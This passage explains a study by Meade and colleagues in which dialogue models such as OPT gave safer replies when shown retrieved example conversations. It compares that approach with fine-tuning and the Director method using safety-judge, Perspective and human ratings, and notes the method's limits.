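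The researchers tested this on messages from DiaSafety, the collection of replies that are harmful only in context. A safety judge rated 57.8% of the replies by OPT-6.7B, an open model, as safe. This rose to 77.6% with the retrieved examples, compared with 74.2% after further training on good replies and 79.8% with Director, which makes toxic tokens less probable as the model writes.

The methods rank differently depending on how the replies are judged. Perspective, the toxicity detector, classified 89.3% of the replies generated with retrieved examples as safe, compared with 94.5% after further training and 97.5% with Director. But Perspective scores each reply without the rest of the conversation, so it may wrongly flag a reply that objects to an offensive remark. When people compared replies from a larger version of OPT, they found the reply generated with examples more considerate in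 56.7% of cases and the reply generated without them more considerate in 14.4%, with the rest tied. They also found the replies generated with examples more engaging.

Stored conversations on harmful topics made models safer here, whereas Wikipedia articles on harmful topics often made them less safe in the other experiments. This is probably because the conversations show the model how to respond, while the articles give it information and come with an instruction to use it. Even randomly chosen conversations helped, though similar ones helped more on one of the two collections of unsafe messages.

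An operator who discovers a new problem could write a few good replies and add them to the store the same day. People can also read the examples and delete bad ones. But the examples only influence the model's replies, and by the first judge's count more than a fifth were still unsafe. The system also has to process ten extra conversations for every reply, even when the user's message is harmless. Meade and colleagues tested only toxicity, in conversations of at most two exchanges, so their results don't show whether stored examples would stop a model from recommending honey for a newborn.
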